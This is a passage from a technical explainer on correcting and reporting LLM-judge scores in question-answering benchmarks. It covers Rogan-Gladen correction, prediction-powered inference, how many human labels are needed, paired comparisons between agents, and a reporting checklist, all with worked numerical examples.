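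A high kappa isn't enough to make uncorrected judge scores reliable either. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on such scores. When the judge was strongly biased but had a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of the tests found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

The last row of the table shows why it is risky to share a calibration set, the sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Sharing is tempting because human labels are expensive, and Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays valid on new data as long as the judge's error rates don't change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when the rates differ between the models being compared. If both models get the same rates, specificity cancels out of the comparison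 and the corrected gap is simply

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Since *J* is below 1, the correction widens every gap, whether or not the gap is real. The false gap of 6 points becomes 6.7 with a *J* of 0.9, and would become 15 with a *J* of 0.4.

In Fiedler's simulations, two models truly differed by five points. In one set of runs, *J* was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. The shared correction became more biased as the gap between the two values grew. When the gap was 0.3, the correction was further from the truth than the raw judge scores, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often.

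**A corrected difference with the wrong sign.** Fiedler also tried the correction on real answers, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the correct answers, so human labels weren't needed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used only Qwen's answers to those questions, as if Qwen were an older model that people had already graded.

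On the 717 biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's. These are the resulting estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
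| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8. Using each model's own error rates avoided a confident wrong ranking, but the interval was too wide for the estimate to be useful.

This test was harder than grading against a gold answer because the judge had to determine on its own whether the reasoning was right. Most of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested on TriviaQA had a much higher *J*, such as about 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo. At that level, a shared correction would still magnify a false gap, but only by 15%.

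Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, each with an interval. A large difference is a reason not to share calibration data between the models. Sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the models were practically tied.

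Comparing *J* alone can miss differences in how the judge grades two agents. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 for one agent, and the reverse for the other. *J* is 0.80 for both. If both agents are right 60% of the time, the judge scores them at 63% and 53%, and applying the same correction to both widens the gap from 10 to 12.5 points. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This requires labels for both agents, so sharing a correction saves much less labeling.

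### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures directly how far the judge's score is from the human one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's score on the answers that people haven't graded. It then subtracts the judge's average excess on the answers that they have:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{rest}} - \left(\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar y_{\text{cal}}\right)$$

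The first term is the judge's score on the answers that people did not grade. The term in brackets is the excess, which is the judge's score on the calibration set minus the accuracy that people found there.

Suppose an agent answers the 2,417 MuSiQue questions, and people grade a random 250 of its answers. They accept 150, and the judge accepts 120 of those 150 and 3 of the other 100. The judge accepts 123 answers, 27 fewer than people did, so its score on this sample is 27/250, or 10.8 points, below the human score. If the judge accepts 49.2% of the other 2,167 answers, PPI adds back the 10.8 points and estimates the true accuracy at 49.2 + 10.8 = 60.0%.

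The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the same result here, but it is more sensitive to chance variation in the judge's score. If the judge's score on the other answers were one point higher, the PPI estimate would rise by one point and the Rogan-Gladen estimate by 1/0.77, or 1.3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI has the lower variance unless the judge is perfect.

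A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

The first term is the human-graded accuracy on the calibration set. The bracket is the judge's score on the remaining answers minus its score on the calibration set, which shows whether the calibration set was unusually easy or hard. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and is about 0.66 in the MuSiQue example. With a bad judge, λ approaches 0, so the estimate relies on the human grades instead of becoming unstable.

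Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, for calibration. The Rogan-Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. Ordinary PPI gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, and PPI++ gave 27 to 30. For some pairs, the interval around the raw judge score missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

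PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's biology test. With labels for both models, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

PPI can give the wrong accuracy when its calibration set doesn't represent the answers being scored. Suppose a researcher reuses the 250 MuSiQue labels for a harder benchmark on which the agent is right only 30% of the time. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will score the agent at 26.1%. PPI adds the 10.8-point correction estimated on MuSiQue and gets 36.9%, nearly seven points too high, whereas Rogan-Gladen gets exactly 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

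PPI is therefore the better choice when people can grade a random sample of each agent's answers on the benchmark itself. Rogan-Gladen is useful when all the labels come from elsewhere, provided there is evidence that the judge's error rates carry over. Using another agent's labels in PPI doesn't remove that condition, because Fiedler proves that a version of PPI that allows for the agents' different accuracies becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula.

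*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which estimates the accuracy and the judge's error rates together instead of correcting the score afterwards.

### How many human labels are needed?

A corrected accuracy is uncertain because the benchmark has a limited number of questions and because the calibration set has a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues' interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimator counts both. With *n* judged answers and a calibration set of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong answers, the standard error is approximately

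$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. In the MuSiQue example, *n* is 2,167, *m*₁ is 150 and *m*₀ is 100. The three terms under the root are 0.000115, 0.000384 and 0.000047, so the uncertainty about sensitivity accounts for 70% of the total. The interval is 60% ± 5.9 points. A researcher who treated the error rates as known would report ± 2.7. One who put an ordinary interval around the raw score would report 49.2% ± 2.1, which excludes the true accuracy by a wide margin.

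The next table gives the half-width of the interval, in points, for the same agent and judge with calibration sets of different sizes. "People alone" means using only the human grades.

| Answers graded by people | People alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 250 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

To get an interval of ± 3 points, a researcher would need about 580 labels with PPI++ and about 1,020 without the judge. Even with perfect grades for all 2,417 answers, the interval would be ± 2.0 points, because the questions are only a sample of those MuSiQue's makers could have written.

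With 500 labels, Rogan-Gladen does worse than the human grades alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, and found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another preference benchmark. Comparing short answers with gold answers is easier than judging preferences. With GPT-4 Turbo's error rates on TriviaQA, a true accuracy of 60% and a very large benchmark, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would require less than a third as many labels as human grading alone.

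Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that a PPI++ estimate is worth. If people grade *m* of *N* answers and the correlation between human and judge verdicts is ρ,

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

In the MuSiQue example, ρ² is 0.57, so 250 labels are worth about 510. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

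Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. A judge that has the gold answer usually grades more accurately than an agent answers multi-hop questions, so this limit matters mostly for agents that answer nearly every question correctly.

Some published rules of thumb for the number of labels are easy to misread. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per system, but that is the minimum for the statistical method to work properly. In the MuSiQue example, 30 labels would give an interval of about ± 12 points. Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example has a raw score of 30% and a false acceptance rate of 30%, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the part of the interval below zero is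 cut off. With a raw score of 50% and the same judge, the formula gives a width of about 21 points for 200 labels, and nearly 900 labels are needed to get below 10 points.

Small calibration sets can also make a judge look perfect. If it rejects all 15 wrong answers in a sample, its estimated specificity is 100%, and the formula assigns no uncertainty to that estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used for each error rate, which changes 15 out of 15 to 16 out of 17, or 94%.

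**Choosing the answers to label.** People should grade a random sample of each agent's answers. If they mainly grade answers whose verdicts look suspicious, the judge's error rates will seem too high, unless the researcher reweights the sample as Feng and colleagues did for FactForm. Arawjo warns against calibrating on answers that the researcher has already used to improve the judge's prompt. The judge will make fewer mistakes on those answers than on new ones, so the correction will be too small.

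Correction adds noise, so a correction based on few labels can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models from Chatbot Arena in 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores gave the right order in 86 splits and the corrected scores in only 46. When the calibration set was four times as large, correction helped GPT-4.1 too: the corrected scores gave the right order in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

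### Comparing agents on the same questions

Two agents that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this by calculating the difference between the agents on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If the separate standard errors are SE*ₐ* and SE*ᵦ* and the correlation between the agents' scores is *r*, the standard error of the gap is

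$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_a^2 + \text{SE}_b^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_a\,\text{SE}_b}$$

Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 questions and get 60% and 56% right. Treating the results as independent gives a gap of 4.0 ± 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. If both are right on 458 questions, only the first on 142 and only the second on 102, the correlation between their results is about 0.5, and a paired comparison gives a gap of 4.0 ± 3.1 points, which excludes zero. Pairing only requires keeping the verdict for each question.

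Pairing reduces noise but not the judge's bias. In the earlier example of two equal agents, it would make the false six-point gap look more certain. To remove the bias, people have to grade both agents' answers to a random sample of the questions. PPI then takes the judge's average gap between the agents on the remaining questions and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the gap on the human-graded ones.

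Measuring small gaps this way takes many human labels. For those two agents, suppose the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 and its errors on one agent are unrelated to its errors on the other. If people graded both agents' answers to 250 MuSiQue questions (500 labels), ordinary PPI would estimate the gap to within about ±5.3 points. Estimating the gap on HotpotQA to within ±3 points would take about 800 questions (1,600 labels).

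Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations, so an agent that misreads one conversation may get many questions wrong. Miller addresses this with a clustered standard error, which allows for correlated results within a group. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

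An agent's answers also vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. Miller suggests running the agent several times and averaging its score on each question. In an example where question difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Counting the repeated answers as extra questions would make the interval too narrow.

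### What a report should state

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Fiedler and Arawjo both propose checklists for reporting judge scores. The following list for question answering draws on those checklists and on the errors described in earlier sections.

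| What to report | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact, dated version | A gap between two papers that comes only from a change of judge |
| The full grading prompt and the human graders' instructions | A lenient rule for vague or partial answers, or human graders who followed a different standard from the judge |
| Temperature, number of runs, the text the judge saw and the treatment of unreadable replies | Verdicts that change between runs, and grader failures that count as wrong answers or refusals |
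| Exact match beside judge accuracy | A lead that depends on wording or format, or a judge that rejects answers identical to the gold one |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with the number of labels behind them | A false gap between agents whose answers the judge treats differently |
| How the researchers chose the labelled answers, and whether they had used them to tune the prompt | Error rates that don't apply to the rest of the answers |
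| The correction method, with intervals that count both test-set and calibration error, and paired intervals for differences | A lead that could be due to chance or to an imprecise correction |
| Every question, gold answer, candidate answer and verdict | Wrong or outdated gold answers, and systematic errors that nobody had looked for |

In the MuSiQue example, the judge scored the agent's accuracy at 49.2%. In a random sample, the judge accepted 120 of 150 correct answers and 3 of 100 wrong ones. The agent's corrected accuracy with PPI++ was 60.0%, with a 95% interval from 55.8% to 64.2%.

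A research group that can't pay for human labels can still show how much its result depends on the judge. If the judge's sensitivity is probably between 0.80 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.90 and 0.97, a model that the judge scores at 49.2% accuracy could have a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 60%, before accounting for sampling error. If the group also releases the model's answers, other researchers can grade a sample and narrow that range.
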